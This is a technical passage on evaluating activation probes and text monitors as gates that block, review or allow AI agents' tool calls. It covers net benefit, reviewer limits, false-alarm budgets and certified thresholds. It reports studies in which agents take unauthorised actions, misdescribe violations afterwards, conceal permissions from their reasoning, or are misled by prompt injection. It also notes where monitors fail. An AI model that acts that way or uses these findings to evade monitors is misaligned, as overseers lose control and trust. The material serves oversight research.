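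These limits assume that r and f don't vary with risk. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption leads doctors to test too little, because many tests give a graded result and the best cut-off depends on the patient's prior risk. A reviewer can likewise demand less evidence before denying a call that the probe scored highly. Suppose a stricter standard let the same reviewer catch 95% of unauthorised calls while wrongly denying 20% of legitimate ones. That standard would be better for any call with a risk above 5%, and it would raise the upper limit of the band from 15.8% to about 34%. To know when to apply it, the reviewer needs the probe's score, or at least which range it falls in.

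### Subtracting the cost of reviews from net benefit

Net benefit can include the burden of reviews. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, ask investigators how many tests they would do to find one true case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 magnetic resonance scans for one high-grade prostate cancer, the "test harm" is 1/30, or 0.033, and they subtract this from the model's net benefit at every threshold.

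For a gate, the equivalent answer is B/c, which is 95 reviews in the example. The harm of one review is then c/B, or about 0.0105, which is also the lower limit of the band for a perfect reviewer. Only escalated calls incur it, so

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × L/B − (share of calls reviewed) × c/B

TP now includes the unauthorised calls that the reviewer denies, and FP the legitimate ones.

*Decision curve analysis*, a tutorial for the statistical package dcurves, shows how much the last term can matter. In its example, an earlier test has sorted 750 patients into high, intermediate and low risk of cancer. High-risk patients get a biopsy. To help decide about the others, the doctor can measure a new marker in everyone or only in those at intermediate risk. If measuring the marker does no harm, measuring it in everyone has the higher net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 24%. With a test harm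 of 1/30, measuring only the intermediate group has the higher net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.0662, compared with 0.0571 for measuring everyone.

The same calculation works for gates A and B if they are two cut-offs on one probe. Of 10,000 calls, 159 score above gate B's cut-off, and 38% of those are unauthorised. Another 921 score between the two cut-offs, and 3.3% of those are unauthorised. Of the remaining 8,920, 0.11% are unauthorised. With the fallible reviewer, the top group is on average too risky to review and should be blocked, the middle group should be escalated, and the bottom group should run.

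| Policy | Reviews | Unauthorised calls stopped | Legitimate calls stopped | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A, blocking only | 0 | 90 | 990 | 0.0038 |
| Gate B, blocking only | 0 | 60 | 99 | 0.0055 |
| Review everything gate A flags | 1,080 | 72 | 50 | 0.0058 |
| Block the top group, review the middle | 921 | 84 | 144 | 0.0067 |

Reviewing every call that gate A flags is only slightly better than using gate B with no reviewer, because the reviewer lets through 12 of the 60 unauthorised calls in the top group. Blocking that group without review stops all 60 and saves 159 reviews.

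If a paper reports only the probe's accuracy, readers can work out the first two rows of this table. For the last two, they also need the share of calls that the gate escalates and the reviewer's two error rates. The evaluator should measure the reviewer's error rates on escalated calls, because these are the ambiguous ones, and a reviewer who catches 80% of all attacks may catch fewer of them. In the example, the developer would do better to let the whole middle group run if the reviewer caught less than 40% of the unauthorised calls in it.

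Some developers will find it hard to put a number on c. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) offers an informal alternative: ask whether the gain is worth the number of tests. Its example is running a model on 100 patients to prevent 39 biopsies. Here, the developer would ask for 921 reviews to stop 24 more unauthorised calls, or about 38 reviews for each call stopped, and would also accept 45 more wrongful denials. A reviewer who approves 37 requests for every attack may also start approving out of habit, which would lower r.

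When people are asked directly for a threshold, their answers can conflict with their own estimates of harm. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors say they would not treat suspected tuberculosis if the probability of disease were below 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were around 2% to 3%, even when the researchers used the doctors' own estimates of those harms. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they fail to prevent. A developer might similarly mind a wrongful block, because users complain about it, more than an attack that the gate let through. It is therefore worth estimating B, L and c separately as well as asking for the threshold directly, and finding out why the results differ.

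### When there are too few reviewers

If the team can review only 200 calls out of every 10,000, instead of the 921 in the middle group, it should review the calls with a risk closest to the threshold probability of 5%, where a review saves the most. The saving is the expected loss from allowing or blocking the call, whichever is lower, minus the expected loss from reviewing it. For the fallible reviewer, this is 0.06 at a risk of 2%, 0.51 at 5% and 0.18 at 12%. The calls with the highest scores are a lower priority for review because they are the ones the gate can most safely block by itself.

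A shortage therefore has the same effect as a higher review cost. The developer can raise c in the formulas until the number of calls in the band matches the number of reviews available. At an effective cost of 0.5, for example, the band narrows to between 3.6% and 9.5%. Calls that drop out of the band revert to the two-action rule, so those below 5% run and those above it are blocked. If a full queue instead blocks every call or runs every call, it will get some of these wrong. Picking calls to review at random also loses most of the benefit of escalation. If the team reviews 200 random calls from the middle group and lets the other 721 run, net benefit falls from 0.0067 to 0.0057, barely above that of gate B alone.

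Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use "realized net benefit" for the net benefit that remains under such a limit. In their example, a hypothetical model guides admissions to intensive care when only three beds are available. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the lost benefit, but with a higher penalty for false positives. An agent developer could similarly call in an engineer from other work when the review queue is full, at a higher c. A hospital has reason to give its last bed to a patient who almost certainly needs it, because the bed is part of the treatment. A review is only a test, so a developer can block a near-certain attack without one.

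*From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility*, a paper on testing in schools, treats a severe shortage of places as a reason for an extreme threshold probability. That makes sense if the school can only give a pupil a place or refuse one. Doing the same for a gate with three actions would mix up two quantities, because a shortage of reviewers changes c but not how bad an attack is compared with a wrongful block.

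A cap on reviews also affects how to compare probes. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.73, in a simulation of hospital readmissions. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but with the 0.85 model they saw many more of the patients who would otherwise have been readmitted. The corresponding test for two probes is to give both the same number of reviews and compare the net benefit of the resulting gates.

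### Setting a false-alarm budget instead

Many developers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1%, instead of estimating how bad each kind of error would be. They then set the cut-off to catch as many unauthorised calls as possible without exceeding that rate. This approach comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Ray reverses it for tool calls, fixing the share of violations that the gate may miss and minimising the share of legitimate calls it blocks. Both versions pick a point on the same curve of missed violations against false alarms, and no gate using the same information can do better than that curve.

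With a false-alarm budget, the developer can set the cut-off using legitimate traffic alone, without knowing the base rate of attacks or having any examples of them. A budget also suits a team with few reviewers, because when attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and limiting the false-alarm rate is nearly the same as limiting the review load.

For a gate that only allows or blocks calls, the false-alarm budget and net benefit give the same cut-off when the slope of the ROC curve at the budgeted false-alarm rate equals (1 − π)/π × p_t/(1 − p_t), where π is the base rate and p_t is the threshold probability. Rousson and Zumbrunn give this value for the slope at the best cut-off. Every budget therefore implies a threshold probability.

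Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed for both legitimate and unauthorised calls, with the same standard deviation and means 2.57 standard deviations apart. This probe would almost exactly match gate A at a false-alarm rate of 10% and gate B at 1%. For common false-alarm budgets, the table shows how many more false blocks the developer accepts to stop one more unauthorised call.

| False-alarm budget | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 0.1% |
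|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 69 |
| 2.7% | 19 | 192 |
| 5% | 39 | 396 |

A developer who would accept 19 false blocks for each attack stopped should choose a budget of 2.7% if 1% of calls are unauthorised, but about 0.2% if only 0.1% are. Keeping the budget at 2.7% at the lower base rate would mean accepting ten times as many false blocks per attack stopped, even though the developer's preference had not changed. Different probes also have different curves, so a standard budget implies a different trade-off between false blocks and missed attacks for each probe.

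A developer can combine the two approaches by treating the false-alarm budget as a ceiling. If users will tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, the developer should still stop at 2.7%, where net benefit is 0.0060, because at 5% it falls to 0.0056. If users will tolerate only 1%, the developer has to set the cut-off by that limit instead of by net benefit, and either accept a lower detection rate or find a better probe.

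## Offline experiments on what probes predict before an agent acts

The gates in the preceding examples had known detection and false-alarm rates, but the evidence for a real probe usually starts with an offline experiment. Researchers fit the probe on activations from some tasks and score it on others. The probe doesn't interfere with the agent, so the experiment measures only prediction. Probes predict tool calls very well, but distinguishing an unauthorised call from the same call made with permission is harder. In the most careful test so far, monitors that read the agent's text did this slightly better than a probe.

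### Whether the model needs a tool and whether it calls one

Sun and colleagues fitted their tool-need probes on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 more, all from a benchmark they built, When2Tool. A model may need a tool because a calculation is too large, because it doesn't know a fact, or because a procedure has too many steps to trace reliably. Each kind of task comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The probes used activations from every layer at the last token of the context. Their AUROC ranged from 0.894 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the six models, to 0.957 for Qwen3-14B.

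Mixing easy and hard tasks inflates a probe's score. The hard factual questions, for instance, concern invented entities and events that no model could have learned about, so a probe can score well just by detecting that kind of question. On medium tasks alone, which models solve only some of the time, AUROC was between 0.831 and 0.907. The probe therefore detects more than the difficulty level, but it may partly be detecting which of 15 environments a task comes from.

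The models' own stated judgement was a worse guide than the probe to whether a tool was needed. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to reason before acting about whether it needed a tool, it described calls without making valid ones, and its accuracy on the tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The probe's AUROC for the same model was 0.927.

Cheng and colleagues trained their two probes, one for need and one for action, on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They scored the probes on a held-out 30% of each set using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across many middle and late layers in most of the four models. On TruthfulQA, it did so in far fewer cases. They suggest that an arithmetic problem's difficulty shows in its length and operators,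 whereas a question about an obscure fact can look just like one about a famous fact. If so, a simple program that reads the problem could make many of the same predictions as the arithmetic probe.

The action probe scored above 0.4 across many layers and tokens on both datasets. Models often failed to call a tool when the need probe gave a probability close to 1 that they needed one, so a high need score is a poor predictor of whether the model will call a tool.

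Tatsat and Shater tested their probes on recorded multi-step agent runs. Probes on raw activations correctly identified whether the next step required a tool about 82% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues' probes were right on 85% to 89% of When2Tool tasks.

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes to predict, before any reasoning, whether a model would call a tool. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In five-fold cross-validation, AUROC on held-out examples was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. Some of the early predictability may be obvious from the prompt. In one benchmark, When2Call, the list of available tools can be empty, which is enough to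 predict that the model won't call one.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal affects the decision. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for the "write" version and answered in text for the "discuss" version. They averaged the difference in activations within each pair to get a vector. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts or subtracting it from the "write" prompts reversed the decision on every held-out pair. In long simulated telecom-support sessions, subtracting the same vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

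These interventions show that the direction influences the decision, which a probe's accuracy alone can't establish. But a monitor may not need the activations, since in the coding pairs a one-line program that looks up the verb would predict every call.

### Which tool the model will choose

A developer might also want to know which tool a model is about to call, for example to start a check on an outgoing email. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tests whether probes can predict this in 12 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. With 14 tools from a simulated airline's booking system, a probe's top prediction matched the model's choice 61% to 89% of the time across five models, compared with about 7% for random guessing. All 14 tools concern the same subject, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the user was talking about flights.

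The same readout gives some warning of mistakes. The researchers compared the current activation with each tool's average activation and measured the gap between the best and second-best matches. In the two largest Gemma 3 models, queries with the narrowest gap led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as those with the widest. Because this compares only the two extremes, it doesn't show what share of all errors a cut-off on the gap would catch. The experiments used single requests with a fixed menu of tools, and the results were less robust in longer conversations.

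### Risk tiers and failed tasks

Tatsat and Shater's Tool-Risk probe classifies an agent's next action as low, medium or high risk. The main version takes as input features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks raw activations into components people can inspect more easily. For GPT-OSS 20B, it classified 90.3% of 987 actions correctly, but 876 of those actions were low risk, so always predicting "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time.

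The errors on high-risk actions are more informative. The probe on inspectable features caught 49 of 69 high-risk actions (71%) and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 actions as high risk. A probe on raw activations did better, catching 64 of 83 (77%) with 8 false alarms among 881. Using inspectable features therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge.

The labels limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Tatsat and Shater assigned each tool to a tier by keywords in its name, and only 21 tools were in the high tier. Once the agent has written the call, a lookup table can assign the same label without error, so the probe's only advantage is that it gives an earlier warning. The probe's strongest features concerned passwords, logins and accounts, which suggests that it partly detects the subject of the conversation.

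Performance dropped sharply on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a different benchmark with different tools. Without retraining, the Tool-Risk probes matched the assigned tier on only 44% to 53% of steps, while the Tool-Need probes matched the correct answer on 78% to 88%. In one stock-trading episode, the risk probe rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up an order and reading account details, although only placing the order was labeled high risk. Tatsat and Shater used rough rules to map the new tools onto their old tiers, so errors in the labels may account for some of the mismatches.

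*Goal-Drift Probes* tests whether a linear probe can predict that an agent will fail its whole task. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked through household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The probe predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. Failing agents may take more steps, so the probe could have been relying on the step number. When the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the activations, AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 in every layer.

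AUROC fell from 0.989 to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two collections of episodes generated with new random seeds, and to between 0.88 and 0.90 on a separate ALFWorld split with about 970 episodes. These lower figures better estimate how the probe would do on new runs. But failing a household task is different from taking an unauthorised action, and an agent can succeed at its task by doing something it had no permission to do.

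### Other explanations for a high AUROC

A probe can score well without detecting what its designer had in mind. Four checks rule out the commonest alternatives.

The test set should include matched negatives, which are legitimate uses of the same actions that appear in the harmful examples. If the harmful examples are all deletions and the harmless ones are mostly file reads, a probe can score perfectly by recognising deletions.

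All examples from a task should be on the same side of the train/test split. Two steps from one episode share most of their text, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe can do well by recognising the episode. A stricter test leaves a whole category of tasks out of the training data.

A text monitor compared with the probe should receive everything up to the point where the probe reads the activations. Otherwise, it could do worse simply because it had less information.

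Researchers often try probes on many layers and tokens and report the best result. If they tried 600 independent probes on labels unrelated to the activations, and each AUROC had a standard error of 0.03, the best would score about 0.59 by luck. Probes on neighbouring layers are correlated, so the best chance score would actually be lower. Researchers can estimate it directly by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

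### Tasks that differ in one fact

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, applied all four checks to unauthorised actions. Their benchmark, CAPE-Bench, has 24 task templates in eight families, such as access grants, data exports and backups. Each task has an unauthorised version and an authorised twin that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or an owner's message. In one example, a finance team wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000. Shutting down one development cluster would achieve this, but its record shows that another team has reserved it and nobody may stop it. In the twin, the deciding fact permits the shutdown.

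The agents were Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. They used mock tools in a simulated environment that recorded whether each action was authorised. After reading the fact that made an action unauthorised, the agents still took that action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model.

Fayyazi and colleagues read activations just after the agent had seen the deciding fact, and again at the end of a turn's reasoning, before it wrote the tool call. They trained the second probe to separate violations from the agent's other actions and from the same critical action in the authorised twin. Each probe was linear and averaged its readings over five layers. They fixed the probes on one set of scenarios and tested them on new ones.

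They also compared each violation only with negatives from the same model and template, then averaged the results. A probe could have raised an ordinary AUROC by recognising templates in which violations are common.

Two text monitors had the same information. One was a classifier trained on word frequencies in everything the agent had read and written. The other was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which read the history and the agent's reasoning without any training on the task.

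| AUROC | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| At the decision, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| At the decision, against the authorised twin | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| At the decision, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The early reading beat chance and both text monitors, but a score of 0.580 means the probe ranked the violating episode above the other one in only 58 of 100 pairs. When the violation was the next action, the probe's score rose to 0.73, but the language-model monitor scored higher, at 0.76. That monitor was also at a disadvantage in the early test because in 48% of cases it ran out of room to reason and had to answer at once.

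While the agent was forming its plan, the trained text classifier scored higher than the probe, with 0.714 against 0.660 two actions before the violation. One action before the violation, the classifier scored 0.778 and the probe 0.756, too close to tell which did better.

At the end of the reasoning, the probe had an overall AUROC of 0.941. Fayyazi and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether it would beat the text monitors at that point, and it didn't. It led the trained classifier by 0.007, well within the margin of error, and trailed the language-model monitor by 0.022 on the cases that monitor scored.

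### Why 0.985 becomes 0.916

A probe can distinguish an unauthorised action from the agent's other actions by the kind of action or by whether it is authorised. The kind of action alone would separate most pairs, since stopping a cluster is different from listing the month's costs. It doesn't help with the authorised twin, because both agents are about to stop the cluster. A probe that recognised only the kind of action would score close to 1 on the first comparison and 0.5 on the second.

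The score of 0.916 is therefore good evidence that the probe detects something about authorisation. But it is a much weaker result than 0.985, which would have been the headline figure without the twins in the test set. At 0.916, the probe puts 8.4% of pairs in the wrong order, more than five times the 1.5% at 0.985.

Text monitors do better against the twin than against other actions because the permission is written in the twin's context, so a monitor only has to find the relevant line and connect it to the action.

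The probe was also less accurate on kinds of task it had not been trained on. When Fayyazi and colleagues left one safety family out of training at a time, AUROC against the authorised twin fell from 0.90 to 0.81. It was still 0.90 for access grants and deletions, but only 0.64 for limits on cost and service levels, where the rule is a budget instead of a permission.

The probe appears to track whether the agent believes an action is authorised, even when that belief is wrong. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, agents treated forged instructions signed in the user's name as genuine. The CAPE-Bench probe tended to score the resulting calls lower than benign calls to the same tools, with AUROCs of 0.28 for gpt-oss and 0.23 for Gemma-4. The difference was not statistically significant in the preregistered test on Gemma-4. A probe that detects violations the agent knows it is committing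 may therefore miss those an attacker has tricked it into.

The refitted procedure averaged 0.46 on shuffled labels, rather than the 0.50 expected by chance. The researchers also found that they could decode ordinary random seeds from the activations. The probe might have learned to recognise the seeds, so they scrambled them and balanced them between the two versions of each task.

### What activations can add to the text

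Anyone with the text and the model's weights could reproduce a probe's score, so, as Gao argued, an ideal text monitor would be at least as accurate as any probe.

Fayyazi and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a limit on every monitor. Before the deciding fact appears, both versions of a task have the same instructions, tools and history, so the text and activations have the same distribution in both. Any monitor must therefore flag the two versions equally often, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the experiment, the AUROC for detecting violations that agents committed before seeing the fact was between 0.48 and 0.51. A gate can catch these violations only by looking up the missing fact before the call runs.

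After the fact appears, the best possible performance is the same for probes and text monitors, but real monitors may fall well short of it. For example, Sun and colleagues ask whether Qwen3-14B will get a particular sum wrong, which depends on that model's abilities. A separate text monitor has to estimate those abilities or run Qwen3-14B, whereas the activations come from the model's own processing of the sum. A simple linear probe may therefore be able to use information that is hard to extract from the text.

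Probes may also be faster and need less computation than a language-model monitor. In CAPE-Bench, the probe's calculation took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, or 32 to 97 milliseconds with an extra pass through the model to collect the activations. The language-model monitor took 33 seconds per call and used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. A smaller monitor, or one that didn't reason at length, would narrow the difference.

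The trained text classifier is a more serious competitor because it doesn't need a language model either, and it still beat the probe against the authorised twin. But because it relies on word frequencies, it may depend heavily on the wording of these 24 templates. Holding out whole safety families, as Fayyazi and colleagues did for the probe, would help test this.

A probe might have a clearer advantage if the agent hides its intentions. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this for false reports, in which an agent misdescribes a violation afterwards. When they told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe forecast false reports with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.652 for the language-model monitor. The trained text classifier scored 0.777, which was within the margin of error of the probe's score. On three of the four models, a combination of several probes beat the trained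 classifier, by 0.884 to 0.791, but the researchers hadn't registered that comparison in advance. The same instruction didn't make the language-model monitor worse at detecting the violation itself. The evidence that probes have an advantage under concealment therefore covers only forecasts of false reports, and it is stronger against the language-model monitor than against the trained classifier.

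### From an AUROC to a gate

Probes with the same AUROC of 0.941 can perform very differently as gates. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed for both violations and legitimate calls, and the developer allows a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate then depends on how widely the violations' scores are spread. The last column gives the net benefit with a base rate of 1% and a threshold probability of 5%.

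| Spread of violations' scores | Detection rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of legitimate calls | 12% | 0.0007 |
| Same as legitimate calls | 45% | 0.0040 |
| Twice that of legitimate calls | 72% | 0.0067 |

All three probes have the same AUROC, but the best has about nine times the net benefit of the worst. An evaluator has to set a threshold and count the errors to find out which probe the developer has.

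Comparing cases within a template makes the AUROC fairer, but it doesn't show whether scores are comparable across tasks, which a gate with a single cut-off requires. Suppose that in one template legitimate calls score 0.2 and violations 0.4, while in another legitimate calls score 0.6 and violations 0.9. The AUROC within each template is a perfect 1, but a cut-off of 0.3 flags every legitimate call in the second template, and a cut-off of 0.7 misses every violation in the first.

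The base rates in these experiments are also artificial. In CAPE-Bench, violations made up 7% of the actions in the test at the decision and a third of the episodes in the early test. A developer therefore has to recalculate net benefit and the share of correct flags using the violation rate in the gate's own traffic.

Offline experiments test probes against what the agent did when nothing stopped it, so they can't show how the agent would react to a block. In Fayyazi and colleagues' gating experiments, intervening on a single violating turn often only postponed the violation.

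## Audits at a fixed alarm threshold

In an audit at a fixed threshold, the evaluator chooses a threshold using one set of cases, then applies it unchanged to different cases and counts the detections and false alarms. This is closer than an AUROC to how a developer would use a probe. Gao audited probes in four settings. The probes ranked cases well, with an AUROC of up to 0.957 when combined with a text monitor, but none qualified as a basis for alarms. In the only setting that involved unauthorised tool calls, thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced nearly twice that rate.

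### What a claim about a monitor has to specify

Gao distinguishes three claims that researchers might make after finding a high AUROC. The weakest is that the information is readable from the activations, which requires only that a probe fixed in advance rank held-out cases well. A stronger claim is that the probe adds predictive value. To support this, adding the probe must improve on a capable text monitor given the same text at the same moment, and the improvement must exceed sampling error. The strongest claim is that the probe supports an alarm policy. This also requires a threshold locked on independent data, a false-alarm rate within the allowed limit on the test set, a useful detection rate and enough harmful cases to measure that rate. Whether acting on the alarms prevents harm is a separate question, because the agent may react badly to being stopped.

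Each claim has to fix eight things. The table gives them for the audit on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark.

| What the claim fixes | In the AgentDojo audit |
|---|---|
| Target: what the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the attacker's planted goal |
| Observability: what a text monitor could have seen | The visible history up to and including the poisoned tool result |
| Identity: what may not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
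| Timing: when the probe reads | Just after the poisoned result, before the model writes its next turn |
| Unit: what counts as one alarm | One attack case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator: the rival monitor | Word and character frequencies, details of the tools, and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model |
| Calibration: the data and rule that set the threshold | The highest safe-attempt scores in 100 separate cases |
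| Cost: what monitoring and alarms cost | Delay from reading activations measured, reviews and blocks not |

If a developer changes any of these, further evidence is needed to show that the old result still applies. For example, a threshold set for ten attempts at a task may be wrong for an agent that gets only one.

### Counting alarms per task

The false-alarm rate can be much higher per task than per call. In Gao's figures, cited earlier, a rate of 5% per call becomes 64.2% per task over 20 independent calls. Many tasks are longer. For *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected about 62,000 agent runs from four benchmarks, with average lengths of 9 to 37 steps. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, a 9-step run would have a 37% chance of at least one, and a 37-step run an 85% chance. To keep the rate at 5% per task over 20 independent calls, the developer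 would need a rate of about 0.26% per call.

Calls in the same task are rarely independent. If p is the false-alarm rate per call and n is the number of calls per task, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if the same few tasks set off an alarm at every call, and np if no task has more than one alarm. With p = 5% and ten calls, the range is 5% to 50%. Collecting more calls won't narrow this range unless the evaluator records which calls belong to the same task.

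*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) quantified a similar problem in clinical trials. Researchers often test for a difference between treatments several times as results come in, and each test includes all the earlier patients, so the tests are strongly correlated. With two equally effective treatments and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% after 5 tests, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20. An agent's context also accumulates, so a probe's scores at successive calls may be correlated too. But the trial figures are only an analogy, and a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on the agent's own tasks.

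Whether rates are counted per action or per episode matters for harm as well as for false alarms. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, aims to limit the share of executed actions that are harmful. *G-CARB* (2026) points out that this share can be small even when most episodes end in harm. If an agent leaks a file once in every 40-step run, only 2.5% of its actions are harmful even though every run does harm.

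### Setting a threshold that holds on new tasks

If a cut-off is chosen because it flags 5% of a sample of legitimate cases, it can easily be too low to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% for the whole population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method on 1,000 datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The true false-alarm rate was above 5% in about half of them.

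Gao uses a stricter method, of the kind that Tong and colleagues proposed, to obtain what the audit calls a certified threshold. It works as follows:

1. Collect m independent legitimate units, such as tasks, that played no part in fitting the probe.
2. Record the highest score in each unit. A unit has at least one false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so this step accounts for repeated calls however strongly they are correlated.
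3. Rank these m scores from highest to lowest, and consider the r-th highest as a threshold. Only scores strictly above it set off an alarm.
4. Let q be the share of all legitimate units, including future ones, whose highest score would exceed that threshold. For continuous scores, q follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores themselves.
5. Take the 95th percentile of that distribution as an upper limit on q, and choose the largest r whose limit is within the budget.

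The Beta distribution arises because the share of the population above a randomly drawn score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The share above the r-th highest of m scores therefore behaves like the r-th smallest of m uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which has this distribution. Tied scores only make the limit more conservative.

With the 100 calibration cases from AgentDojo, setting the threshold at the second-highest score gives an upper limit of 4.7%, and setting it at the third-highest gives 6.2%. A 5% budget therefore requires the second-highest score. For a 10% budget, the method selects the fifth-highest, which gives a limit of 8.9%.

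The method also requires a minimum number of units. The most cautious threshold it can select is the single highest score. This threshold is too low for a 5% budget only if all m units happened to fall outside the top 5% of the population, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability is 0.051 for 58 units and 0.048 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. In general, for a budget α,

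m ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − α)

This gives 29 units for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. The units must be independent, so 59 calls from three tasks do not count as 59 units.

Using only the minimum number of units also makes the gate raise too few alarms. With 59 units and the highest score as the threshold, the expected false-alarm rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. That is about a third of the 5% allowed, so the gate misses cases that a lower threshold would catch.

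*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a guarantee that holds with high probability with one that holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. The average guarantee is weaker but requires less data, with 19 units needed for a 5% budget and 9 for a 10% budget. However, a developer has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative.

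Huang and colleagues used the average version for a monitor that reads records of an agent's steps and predicts failure. They calibrated the threshold on 136 to 1,111 successful runs per benchmark to target a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The rates on test runs averaged about 7% to 13%, depending on the benchmark and how far ahead the monitor predicted. The highest rates came from a benchmark with 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, where sampling error alone could produce an overshoot of two or three percentage points. The test was also fairly easy, because all of its tasks had appeared in the training data.

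A monitor can also combine evidence from successive scores. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with a sequential statistical test that aims to control false alarms over the whole run. Schirmer and colleagues compared this test with a single threshold for detecting incorrect solutions to math problems. The test tended to catch more incorrect solutions but raised the alarm much later. That delay is a serious drawback for a gate, which has to act before the harmful call runs.

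### Results in the four settings

Gao compared a text monitor, a probe and a combination of the two. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the false-alarm rate on the test set, then the detection rate.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes text | Text | 0.940 | 0.3%, 38% | 5.0%, 67% |
| | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
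| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61% | 11.8%, 74% |
| | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5% | 20.0%, 58% |
| | Probe | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| Web agent | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

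The high-stakes setting comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The probes detect text suggesting that an interaction could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice, so they target a property of the input, not an agent's actions. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

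The gate had an AUROC of 0.957 but a detection rate of only 64% at the 5% false-alarm budget. With only 69 calibration units, the method had to use the highest calibration score as the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on the test set was 0.7%, well below the budget. More calibration data would allow a lower threshold and probably more detections. Combining the probe with the text monitor raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points over the text monitor alone (95% interval 15 to 43), so the probe clearly added something here.

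In the refusal setting, the probe predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts its answer, whether the model will refuse the request. With 372 calibration units, a shortage of data was less of a problem. Even an uncertified threshold aimed directly at the 5% budget would have caught only 75% of refusals, because the scores of refused and answered requests overlap. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 are also in the training set. On the other 762, the combination caught 71% of refusals at the 5% budget, still 8 points more than the text monitor.

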